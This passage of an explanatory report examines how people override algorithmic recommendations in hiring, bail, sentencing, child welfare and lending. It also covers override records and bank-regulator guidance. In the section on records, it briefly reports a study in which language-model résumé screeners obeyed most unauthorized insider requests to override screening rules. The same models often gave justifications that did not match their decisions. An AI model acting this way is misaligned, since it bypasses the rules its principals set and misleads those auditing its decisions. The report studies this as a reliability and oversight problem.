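| Recruiters who used the list: all candidates | 0.854 |

The figure for the AI alone shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted as many of the AI's top-ranked candidates as the recruiters contacted. Human involvement made the lists fairer in every version of the process, and the combination of AI and recruiter produced the fairest lists.

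Recruiters decided job by job whether to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the post looked to fill, so the comparison between those who used it and those who skipped it is unreliable. For the jobs where recruiters used the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, against 0.699 for all jobs, so the AI's ratio for the skipped jobs must have been lower, at roughly 0.68. This suggests that a balanced group of candidates was probably easier to find for the jobs where recruiters used the list, regardless of who searched. That could account for much of the difference between 0.854 and 0.813.

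A comparison within the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top candidates and 0.791 for the candidates the recruiters took from the list. The recruiters thus removed a little over a quarter of the shortfall from equality, which is a ratio of 1. This is the best evidence in the three studies that reviewers can correct a biased recommendation.

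The recruiters did so without seeing anyone's gender, because Jobindex had hidden names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from the search results since 2021. Kaya and Bogers worked out gender afterwards from what candidates had once reported or from their first names. They suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but recruiters would have had to guess gender from things like a candidate's career. It seems at least as likely that they were judging CVs on their merits and disagreeing with a ranking that undervalued women. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from the period when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

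Selection was fairer at the stages where recruiters had read more about the candidates. Among candidates from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose summary a recruiter saw, 0.743 for those whose CV the recruiter opened, and 0.791 for those the recruiter contacted. Differences between Jobindex recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance between jobs, so their shared procedure may have mattered more than who followed it. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues varied much more in how well they overrode an algorithm.

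There is also no sign that fairer lists were worse. Candidates were very slightly more likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced (correlation 0.067). Jobindex doesn't know who eventually got the jobs, so nobody can tell whether the improvement carried through to employers' hiring decisions.

Even the best overall ratio was below 1, and ratios varied widely between types of work. Recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, comparing only people with CVs in that category, and 0.73 in childcare, where most CVs were women's. For executives and board members it was 1.39. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, because the researchers didn't check whether the men and women were equally qualified for each post.

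### Smaller experiments

Other experiments suggest that reviewers often correct bias only partly, and that how much they correct depends on the tool. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), online workers picked the four people in a given occupation from eight short biographies. Without help, they recognised male surgeons 6 percentage points more often than female ones, a gap that could be chance. With advice from a simple word-counting model that had a 16-point gap, their gap became 16 points. With advice from a neural network that had a 7-point gap, their gap was 3 points. The screen looked the same in both cases, but people accepted 81% of the word-counting model's mistakes about surgeons and 65% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suspect that the simpler model's choices made more intuitive sense to people.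 But random advice also left a 13-point gap on this task, so the surgeon figures may be partly due to chance.

In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people in Germany a simulated tool that scored job applicants out of 100, and let them change the scores. In the biased version, Turkish applicants scored 10 points below equally qualified Germans. About 60% of those who used this version didn't notice the bias even when asked directly. Yet they changed the scores more than people with the unbiased version did, mostly by lowering some Germans' scores and raising one Turkish applicant's. Judging by the average changes, they closed about 4 points of the 10-point gap. People can evidently correct some unfair scores one at a time without noticing a pattern.

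A recommendation meant to help a minority can fail too. The tool in *Michael is better than Mehmet* was biased against Turkish applicants. In another German experiment, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, the AI recommended candidates of a different race from the majority. Participants who received these recommendations tended to choose fewer minority candidates than participants who received no recommendations. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion.

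### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Wilson and colleagues start with people who choose evenly and find that a biased tool makes them worse. Kaya and Bogers start with a biased tool and find that people make it better. Both can happen at once, if people with a tool end up somewhere between their own choices and its recommendations:

| | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool |
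|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, moderate bias (Wilson and colleagues) | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| Favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, severe bias (Wilson and colleagues) | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Women's chance of selection relative to men's, candidates from the AI's list (Kaya and Bogers) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

People using the severely biased tool moved about four-fifths of the way from their own choices to its recommendations, and those using the moderately biased one moved the whole way. Recruiters using the Danish list moved only about a fifth of the way, although this estimate is rougher because the recruiters working without the list were filling different jobs. The results therefore differ mainly in how strongly the tool influenced people, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

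The most important difference between the studies is probably whether reviewers had anything besides the recommendation on which to base a decision. The American participants had four equally good candidates and a recommendation. The Danish recruiters had detailed CVs from very different candidates, and they decided who suited a job as part of their daily work. They could also see later how many candidates had responded positively. The professionals in Italy and Germany had little information but still resisted their tool. They did so almost at random, without singling out its unfair recommendations.

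Jobindex recruiters also have more at stake. They get poor responses if they contact unsuitable people, whereas participants in the American study lost nothing by agreeing with the tool. And recruiters who can take any number of names from a list of 100, then search for others, have much more room for judgement than someone with two recommendations among five CVs.

### When correction seems to happen

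Reviewers seem most likely to correct a biased tool when they can judge the applicants independently of it. This fits the Danish results and the fact that the other two large studies found little useful correction. It also fits studies of accuracy, which find that people add most when they know something the tool doesn't. But nobody has tested this directly by giving the same reviewers the same biased tool with more or less information about the applicants.

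The reviewers' own choices also have to be fairer than the tool's. Jobindex's recruiters had a ratio of 0.81 when working alone, compared with 0.71 for the tool, so their influence was bound to help. If they had favoured men more than the tool did, the same independence would have made the lists worse. The gender results from Italy and Germany show that a reviewer's bias towards women can also partly cancel out a tool's bias towards men. The result may look fair even though nobody has corrected either bias, and it would change if the employer replaced the reviewer or the tool.

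Knowing about the bias seems to matter less than one might expect. The Danish recruiters reduced a gender gap that they couldn't see, while the professionals in Italy and Germany followed the biased model as often as the fair one despite a written warning. A warning might be more effective if it came with instructions, as those professionals requested, but the experiment didn't test that.

Finally, reviewers need access to the people the tool has disadvantaged. The fairest group at Jobindex came from the recruiters' own searches, where they could find women the AI had left off its list. But the manager in the earlier example sees only the 170 men and 130 women her tool passed. To equalise the numbers, she would have to reject 40 of the men and none of the women, and the women the tool wrongly rejected would still not get an interview.

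## How can overrides add bias or feed it back into the system?

An employer could help the women its tool wrongly rejected by letting the manager see all 1,000 applications. The manager could then accept applicants the tool rejected, as well as reject those it accepted. But she would also have more room to treat men and women differently, and she could create a gap between them that wasn't in the tool's decisions.

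### Equal recommendations, unequal overrides

Suppose a tool passes 150 of the 500 applicants in group A and 150 of the 500 in group B, so the adverse impact ratio is 1.0. The manager, who can see everyone, then makes 80 overrides:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The tool passes | 150 | 150 |
| The manager rescues | 30 | 10 |
| The manager turns away | 10 | 30 |
| Applicants who go forward | 170 | 130 |
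| Selection rate | 34% | 26% |

The ratio falls to 0.76, although the manager overruled only 8% of the recommendations. She overruled the tool at the same rate in both groups, 40 times in each, but her overrides mostly helped applicants in group A and mostly hurt those in group B. She passed 30 of the 350 group A applicants whom the tool had rejected, but only 10 of the 350 in group B. She rejected 10 of the 150 group A applicants it had passed, and 30 of the 150 in group B.

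A few overrides can have this large an effect because the tool rejects most applicants. Group B lost a net 20 people to overrides, which is 4% of its applicants but 13% of those the tool had passed.

The manager may have had a good reason for each override, or she may have given borderline applicants the benefit of the doubt more often when their careers looked like her own, without ever comparing those applicants with the other borderline ones.

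### The same advice in different courts

The best evidence that people respond unequally to identical advice comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in the law as a natural experiment. Judges there already received a risk level for each defendant, based on a score from 0 to 24. From June 2011, if the score was below 14, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant has to post to get out of jail. They received no recommendation for defendants with higher scores. Because the scoring did not change, Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

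Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of the cutoff in about 142,000 cases. The recommendation increased lenient decisions, those without money bail, by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. That is a large effect for this field, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review of the research that algorithmic tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

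The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants, compared with 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with scores below 14 had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it, and the gap remained when Albright compared people with identical scores.

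Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if every judge had followed the tool. Albright calculates that it would have been 3.3 points across all cases. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so nearly two-thirds of it came from judges' discretion.

Most of this racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendations less often with everyone, so it doesn't mean that each judge treated Black defendants worse. When Albright's analysis let the response to the recommendations vary by judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker.

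Albright suggests that the recommendations shielded these elected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime, and that judges in racially mixed places may have felt less protected. This resembles the blame model of McLaughlin and Spiess, but the explanation is uncertain because the link with defendants' race was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural.

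The same thing could happen at a company with several branches. Suppose a tool recommends 100 people from each of two equally large groups of applicants. Eighty of the group A candidates and 20 of the group B candidates applied to the first branch, and the rest applied to the second. The first manager accepts 90% of the recommended candidates and the second accepts 60%, without regard to group:

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
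|---|---|---|
| First branch | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Second branch | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Total | 84 | 66 |

The company's ratio is 0.79, although neither manager favoured anyone. Training the managers to treat the groups alike wouldn't help, because they already do.

### Discretion in sentencing

The evidence from sentencing is more mixed. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s. It recommended keeping low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, but judges did so in only 44% of those cases.

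Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities, although they couldn't rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, disparities grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a high-risk Black defendant from jail than a white one with a similar score and guideline sentence. Among low-risk defendants, the difference wasn't significant.

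In a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, the researcher Yi-Jen Ho did find a racial difference among low-risk offenders. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges disproportionately rejected recommendations for alternatives such as probation when the offender was Black. Black offenders' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders.

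Ho also found that about 14% of offenders committed new crimes when the judge accepted a recommended alternative, compared with about 26% when the judge chose jail instead. Ho reads this as a sign that following the tool reduces reoffending. But the judges may have noticed something worrying about the people they jailed, in which case their overrides would have been partly well informed, even if they applied a harsher standard to Black offenders.

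Some selective overrides are deliberate. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but courts have traditionally seen youth as a reason for mercy. In a simulation, following the tool in every case would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, so judges' discretion protected young defendants, although it also hurt some Black defendants.

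### A Swedish food retailer

Hiring managers can also undo the balance of a candidate list. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retail companies as it switched from one to the other. The company had hoped that algorithms would make recruitment more inclusive, but diversity fell. Bursell and Roumbanis conclude that the main cause was an unintended effect of how people and algorithms interacted, rather than bias in the algorithms.

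Bursell described what appears to be the same study in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse work, answered questions about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm then produced a list of qualified candidates for the recruiting managers.

People with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as everyone else, and the list included them in proportion to their numbers. The managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them. But they invited women to interview in proportion to women's share of the list.

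The study didn't identify the cause of this result, but prejudice alone can't easily explain it, because recruiters chose a more diverse group when they controlled the whole process. Bursell suggests that recruiters may have their own way of creating diversity under the traditional process, even if it isn't the most meritocratic. Managers who receive a finished list would have less opportunity to do this. They might also assume that the software has already dealt with fairness, though this is speculation.

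The result is almost the reverse of the one at Jobindex, where recruiters made a biased list fairer. One difference is that Jobindex hid candidates' names, while the Swedish managers seem to have seen them. The Swedish company was also changing its whole recruitment process, so other differences between the old and new systems may have contributed.

### When the tool and the manager share a bias

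Disagreement isn't the only danger. A manager may leave a tool's mistakes alone because she would have made them herself.

Companies typically train screening tools on past human screening decisions because they have much more data on those decisions than on job performance, according to *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025). LinkedIn's recommendation tool for recruiters, for instance, learns from recruiters' choices because LinkedIn can't see how well the people they chose did the job. If past recruiters undervalued foreign qualifications, a tool trained on their decisions will probably do so too, and a manager who also undervalues them will find the tool's low scores reasonable.

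Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes and the manager, judging independently, would notice 70 of them. If the tool learned 60 of the 100 from managers like her, she would accept all 60 and notice 70% of the other 40. She would then catch 28 mistakes instead of 70, even though she is just as careful.

Reading the CV before seeing the score might help a manager who tends to copy the tool's advice decide better, but a manager who shares the tool's bias would still reach the same wrong answer.

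Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that this kind of agreement can also weaken attempts to make hiring more equal. In their mathematical model, a tool shortlists equal numbers of men and women even though more men applied. A manager with no gender bias then hires the people she rates highest. The result depends on θ, the correlation between the tool's scores and the manager's, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rank everyone identically.

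Suppose a tool shortlists ten men and ten women from a pool of 70 men and 30 women with the same spread of ability. It has to choose the top seventh of the men but the top third of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the tool's, those lower scores don't affect her choices, and about half of her hires are women. If she ranks everyone exactly as the tool does, she hires the people with the highest scores, and about 30% of her hires are women, the same share as if the tool had never balanced the shortlist.

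Parasurama and Ipeirotis examined where real employers fall between these extremes, using records of 799,000 applicants to eight US technology firms. They trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions from CVs and job details, and another to predict hiring managers' decisions. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), possibly because CVs give clearer evidence of technical skills.

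They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants:

| | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Applicants | 31% |
| Shortlist | 50% |
| Finalists | 41% |
| Finalists for engineering and technical jobs | 36% |

Balancing the shortlist helped in the simulation, but managers' choices removed almost half the gain. The estimate of agreement may be too high, because both models used the same written material and omitted anything managers learned in interviews. The firms' recruiters made the original screening decisions, so the study shows only what a tool trained on those decisions might do.

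The model also implies that an employer usually makes better hires when the tool and the manager agree less, provided each predicts performance as well as before. This is because a second opinion that repeats the first adds little information.

### How decisions become training data

A manager's decisions can also affect applicants she never meets. If the employer retrains its tool on those decisions, they become examples for the next version to imitate.

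In the example with two groups of 500, the manager overrode 80 recommendations and accepted the other 920. All 1,000 decisions could go into the training data, even though an acceptance doesn't show whether she read the file. Suppose the tool had wrongly rejected 20 people in group B because it didn't recognise their qualifications, and she overrode two of those rejections. The data would record the other 18 as human decisions, although they were the tool's mistakes. The next version would then learn from two examples that such people deserve an interview and from 18 that they don't.

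Her selective overrides would enter the data in the same way. Suppose the new version learns to reproduce her results exactly, passing 34% of group A and 26% of group B. It doesn't need to know anyone's group if it can use stand-ins such as postcodes. Another 500 people from each group apply, and she rescues and turns away the same proportions of each group as before. The employer then retrains the tool again:

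| Round | The tool passes (A, B) | The manager passes (A, B) | Ratio after the manager's decisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150, 150 | 170, 130 | 0.76 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 170, 130 | 187, 115 | 0.61 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 187, 115 | 201, 103 | 0.51 | 7.3% |

The gap grows even as the manager appears to agree with the tool slightly more. If she stopped overruling it after the first round, her override rate would be zero, but the ratio would stay at 0.76 and the gap would seem to come entirely from the software.

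A real tool wouldn't copy her so perfectly. Its proxies for group membership might be weak, and the employer might notice the gap and correct it. Feedback can also spread good decisions. If she had overridden the rejections of all 20 people with unfamiliar qualifications, the next version might have learned to recognise those qualifications.

Training the tool on job performance would avoid copying managers' decisions directly, but the selective outcomes problem would remain. The employer would have performance data on the people the manager accepted but not on the 30 group B applicants she rejected. Even pymetrics depended on whom its clients had already hired, because it compared applicants with current employees instead of learning from managers' decisions.

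An experiment by MIT economist Danielle Li and her colleagues suggests how much a hiring tool's way of learning can matter. Axios' *When robots are recruiters* (2020) explains that they tested several algorithms on a Fortune 500 company's data about applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Li told HR Dive that the usual method, which learns from past outcomes, would have improved hiring rates but nearly eliminated Black and Hispanic candidates. Another algorithm gave extra weight to applicants it was uncertain about, so that it could learn from trying them. It selected fewer women than the usual method, so it didn't help every group.

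The evidence for the different parts of this cycle is uneven:

| Part of the cycle | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People apply identical advice unequally | Albright | Real bail decisions |
| Managers make a balanced list less diverse | Bursell and Roumbanis | Real hiring decisions |
| A tool learns from recruiters' choices | LinkedIn's tool, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe it | Real system |
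| A manager who agrees with the tool weakens a balanced shortlist | Parasurama and Ipeirotis | Simulation based on real applications |
| Learning from past outcomes narrows who gets an interview | Li and colleagues | Test on a company's past data |
| Repeated retraining widens the gap | The three rounds above | Invented numbers |

Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, describes a theoretical cycle in which hiring tools turn advantages such as elite degrees and professional connections into signals of merit, and employers trust the resulting scores because they look objective. People without those advantages then lose out repeatedly. The account is plausible, but Xiao offers no data on how fast such a cycle runs or whether employers interrupt it.

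### When overrides reduced disparities

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from child welfare. Since 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, the tool produces a score from 1 to 20. A worker then decides whether to open an investigation.

An unnecessary child protection investigation can seriously harm a family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, GroupLens, 2022) reports that more than half of all Black children in the United States go through an investigation, warranted or not, which is twice the proportion for white children. One county adopted an algorithmic tool partly to reduce racial bias, but the paper found that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal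 than the decisions workers made while using it. On this evidence, the workers' overrides reduced the disparity.

An opinion article, City Journal's *Big Data Can Save Kids*, calls this a strange comparison because the county never uses the tool without a human. It argues that the tool as people use it has not increased racial bias. The objection confuses whether workers correct the tool with whether adopting it was a good idea. The first question requires comparing workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have done, and the second requires comparing decisions before and after the tool arrived. Workers could have made the tool's recommendations fairer whether or not the county was better off with it.

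Even on the second question, a smaller gap isn't necessarily good news. NCCPR (2019), the blog of an advocacy group that opposes predictive tools in child welfare, accepts an evaluation's finding that racial disparities in opening cases fell after the tool's introduction, but objects that this happened because workers opened more cases on white children. That would make the figures more equal without reducing investigations of Black families. Similarly, a hiring manager who evens out the numbers only by rejecting more people from the favoured group doesn't hire any more people from the other group.

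*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of social workers responding to real reports of abuse or neglect, also supports human judgement. It reports that human oversight of an algorithm improved both efficiency and equity. One proposed reason is that people may have more information than the algorithm and may care about things other than accuracy, including equity. That fits the evidence from lending and from Jobindex, where people also had more information than a score.

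This kind of protection may depend on people who learned the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of screening at a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a case for investigation, so their independence didn't always favour families, and the study found no sign that workers' experience affected Black and white children differently. But if newer staff generally rely more on the score, an employer with high turnover could lose its most independent reviewers within a few years, even if it never retrains the tool.

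## What can records of overrides show about the system?

An employer can find out whether newer managers rely more on the score only if it records what the tool recommended and what each manager decided. These records can also help it audit the tool, because a pattern of overrides may point to a fault. US bank regulators have told lenders to track overrides of credit scores since at least the 1990s, so lending is the best guide to what hiring records could show.

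### What a useful record holds

A bare count of overrides tells an employer very little. It needs the following for every recommendation, including those that managers accepted:

| Item | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The original recommendation, with the score, the cutoff and the version of the tool | Whether the decision departed from the advice, and how far |
| The decision, or a note that nobody opened the file | Whether the lack of an override means agreement or no review |
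| The order of events | Whether the manager formed a view before seeing the score |
| The reviewer's name | Whether a pattern comes from one manager or from many |
| The stated reason | What the tool may have missed |
| Time spent | Whether the manager could have read the file |
| Later results | Whether the person hired did well |

The system's original recommendation can be hard to preserve. Talenteria now lets recruiters replace a match score with their own, and if the new number overwrites the old one, the record no longer shows the disagreement. With language models, a recruiter can also lose the original by getting a model to change its recommendation and then accepting the new one, which a simple log will record as agreement. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and included requests to override the screening rules. Without strict controls,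 the models complied with about 65% of the requests from insiders who had no authority to make them. Clear permission rules, kept separate from the résumé text, could cut this to 1%.

An employer can learn more from an override rate if reviewers record their own judgments before seeing the tool's scores. Suppose the manager in the 1,000-applicant example does this for each of the 300 applicants and would reject 60. After seeing that the tool passed all 60, she changes her mind about 30 and rejects the other 30. Her override rate is still 10%, but the employer can now see that in half of the cases where she first disagreed with the tool, she changed her mind after seeing its scores.

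The length of time a file was open is weaker evidence. A long time doesn't show that the manager read the file, since it can stay open on a screen while they are at lunch, but three seconds is too short to read a CV.

The hiring records that researchers have used all lack something on this list. For example, the pymetrics data lack managers' decisions, and the Jobindex data lack final hires. The employers in these studies may have kept more records than the researchers received.

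Ordinary recruitment software is built to move applicants from one stage to the next. A log of those moves shows that someone rejected an applicant, but it doesn't show an override unless it also includes the score that person saw. Zhao and Wei warn that records of recruiters' behaviour combine the effects of several factors. An applicant whom nobody contacted may have been unqualified, uninterested, or so far down the list that no recruiter saw him. They also treat companies' own documents as evidence of how a product is designed, not how well it works. A vendor's description of its audit trail doesn't show whether managers fill in the reasons or whether anyone reads them.

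### Counting in both directions

Lenders have their own names for the two kinds of override. A high-side override refuses someone above the cutoff, so it is a downward override. A low-side override approves someone below the cutoff, so it is an upward one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the main US bank regulators, gives each its own rate in the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007):

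- high-side rate = refused applicants above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff
- low-side rate = approved applicants below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

The manager who rejected 30 of the 300 has a high-side rate of 10% and a low-side rate of 0 out of 700. The low-side rate is more useful to the employer because it shows that no rejected applicant got back in. The employer still needs the note about unopened files to learn that nobody tried to reinstate any of them.

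Calculating the low-side and high-side rates separately also reveals selective override. The manager whose overrides lowered the adverse impact ratio from 1.0 to 0.76 overruled the tool equally often in both groups. But her low-side rate was 8.6% for group A and 2.9% for group B, and her high-side rate was 6.7% for group A and 20% for group B.

Comparing managers' override rates takes a lot of cases. A manager who overrules the tool twice in 20 cases has a rate of 10%, but her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Even a precise rate isn't enough to judge how well she decides, since the good and bad bail judges overruled their algorithm about equally often.

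The trade site BankersOnline answered a question about a supposed rule that examiners look for discrimination once lenders' overrides pass 10%. It said examiners were rumoured to use this figure, but the written procedures didn't include it. The FDIC manual lists both high and very low numbers of exceptions as warning signs, since a lender may have few exceptions only because its policy is too vague for anyone to break.

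Every figure an employer can compute has at least one innocent explanation and one worrying one:

| Finding | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One manager overrides often | Her jobs differ from those the tool was built for | She is overconfident |
| One manager seldom overrides | She checks the advice and finds it sound | She accepts it without reading |
| Override rates differ between groups | The tool makes more mistakes about one group, and managers correct them | Managers give one group the benefit of the doubt |
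| Override rates are equal across groups | Managers treat everyone alike | They rescue people in one group and reject people in the other |
| Many upward overrides | The tool misses a common qualification | Managers are letting in their friends |
| Few upward overrides | Few good applicants score low | Nobody reads the low scorers' files |
| Many downward overrides | Interviews reveal facts the tool lacked | Managers reject people for their accents |
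| Few downward overrides | The tool passes few unsuitable people | Managers wave through everyone it passes |
| People hired against the advice do better than others | Managers have useful private information | Managers dare to override only in the safest cases, so other good applicants lose out |
| People hired against the advice do worse | Higher scorers turned the job down | Managers are making mistakes or doing favours |

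A change in overrides over time also needs careful interpretation. In the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), the regulator accepts that overrides may rise for a while after a lender adopts a new scoring system, until the lender's staff trust the system.

### Checking the reasons

The FDIC sorts overrides into three types. An informational override is based on a fact that the score left out, a policy override follows a special rule, and an intuitional override is based on someone's judgement. US probation officers, for instance, may override a risk classification for listed policy reasons such as mental health problems, according to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*.

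The informational type is the most useful for improving a tool. Suppose 18 of the manager's 30 rejections carry the reason "cannot work nights". The employer learns that it should ask about night work on the application form. If the other 12 say "not a good fit", the employer learns almost nothing about the tool from them, and may want to look into how the manager judges candidates.

A stated reason may not be the real one. Roy and colleagues found that the language models they tested often gave justifications that didn't match their decisions, and a manager choosing from a drop-down menu can pick whatever sounds respectable. But an employer can check whether she applies the reason consistently. The procedure that bank examiners follow in the FDIC's *Fair Lending* manual adapts easily to hiring. To check whether a manager favours men when she makes upward overrides, an auditor would:

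1. List the men she advanced despite a failing score, with her reasons and the lowest score among them.
2. Find the women she rejected who scored at least that much.
3. See whether any of her reasons for advancing the men also apply to those women.
4. Ask her to explain each case where one does.

If the reviewer accepted a man despite a failing score of 41 because of his volunteer work, but rejected a woman with similar volunteer work who scored 44, the reviewer should explain the difference. To test downward overrides, the auditor takes the women the reviewer rejected despite a passing score and looks for men the reviewer accepted with the same or a lower score and the same supposed weakness.

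This is a much better test than comparing override rates because it compares actual files. It works only if the employer kept the rejected applicants' files and the manager saw them. It also tests only how the manager treated applicants, so a tool could mark down every woman's volunteer work and still pass.

### How the people hired against advice turn out

Later results can help separate good overrides from bad ones if the employer compares the right people. Someone hired despite scoring just below the cutoff will probably do worse than the average hire, who scored well above it, even if the override was sensible. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, recommends a fairer comparison for lending in its *Credit Card Lending* booklet. The lender compares applicants approved despite scoring below the cutoff, called low-side overrides, with those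 who only just passed. In theory, the overrides just below the cutoff should do better than the applicants just above it, presumably because someone picked them out for a good reason.

The booklet includes a sample tracking table. It doesn't state the cutoff, but approvals drop from 89% to 15% below a score of 650, so the cutoff is presumably there. These are four of its rows:

| Credit score | Approved | Refused | Approved loans that went bad |
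|---|---|---|---|
| 650–674 | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
| 600–624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| Below 600 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The overrides just below 650 went bad more often than the marginal passes, so the loan officers don't seem to have picked especially good risks. But the difference is only about two borrowers, since 8% of 60 loans is about five and 5% would be three. The 100% rate in the bottom row is also based on only two borrowers.

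Hiring numbers are usually smaller still. Suppose an employer hires 12 people against the tool's advice and 120 in line with it. After six months, three of the 12 (25%) and 24 of the 120 (20%) have left. Allowing for chance, the true leaving rate for people hired against the tool's advice could be anywhere from about 30 percentage points higher than for the others to 20 points lower.

The employer should also keep the override on an employee's record after she has settled into the job. The FDIC makes a similar point about loans, where removing the code that marks an exception can spoil later comparisons. Someone other than the manager who made the override should judge how it turned out, because the manager has an interest in being proved right.

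None of this works for downward overrides, because of the selective outcomes problem. The tracking table has no bad-loan rate for the people the bank refused.

### A fault in the tool or in the people?

US bank regulators have interpreted frequent overrides in two ways. In its 2007 chapter on scoring, the FDIC mostly treats them as poor discipline by the lender. It warns that a large number of overrides amounts to having no cutoff score and makes it hard to tell whether the scoring system works. The Federal Reserve and the OCC took a different view in their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty model. The FDIC later adopted that guidance too. Under it, every override is a sign that the model has some limitation, and a bank probably needs to revise its model if overrides are frequent or consistently improve results.

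The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* suggests another possibility, that the score doesn't match the lender's goal. Similarly, a hiring tool may predict who will stay a year when managers are looking for future supervisors. The managers could then disagree with the tool even if its predictions are accurate and their own judgments are sound.

An employer can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right, but later results can help. Frequent overrides suggest that the tool is missing something managers know if the overrides turn out well, and that the managers' judgment is at fault if they turn out badly, as they did in the study by Hoffman and colleagues. An employer that had followed only the first half of the 2011 advice might have rebuilt a test that was already better than the managers overruling it.

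On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) bulletin, which had told banks to review how overrides performed and listed excessive overrides among the problems examiners had found.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, getting feedback from its users, and tracking exceptions, though it never mentions overrides. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that screens CVs, even at a large bank.

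More specific advice remains in the OCC's credit card booklet, which calls override analysis an important part of checking a model and suggests tracking results by reason, channel, score band and the person who approved the loan. The booklet cites both of the withdrawn documents, so parts of it are out of date, but an OCC web page still refers readers to it. The August 2025 edition of the FDIC's fair lending manual still has examiners collect the number of high-side and low-side overrides. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) also had a part D, on disparate impact in credit scoring, but the FDIC's 2025 edition skips from C to E.

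These documents are for bank examiners, and employers in general have never had to follow them, but they show what a regulator with decades of experience thought worth counting.

### The 700 nobody reviewed

The largest gap in an override record is that it leaves out the applicants no manager saw. The manager's 10% override rate would be the same whether the 700 rejected applicants included no suitable people or 300, and more detail about her 30 overrides wouldn't show how many there were.

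Checking only the applicants who nearly passed would not be enough either. In the earlier example, 35 of the 700 applicants deserved an interview, and 15 of those 35 were among the 100 closest to the cutoff. Someone who checked only those 100 and assumed the rest were similar would estimate that 105 of the 700 deserved an interview, three times the true number.

A random sample avoids this. Suppose the employer draws 70 of the 700 rejected applications at random, removes the scores, and has experienced recruiters decide which applicants are qualified. They pick 14, which is 20%. Because another 70 files would have given a somewhat different answer, the employer should allow a margin of error, calculated in the usual way for 95% confidence:

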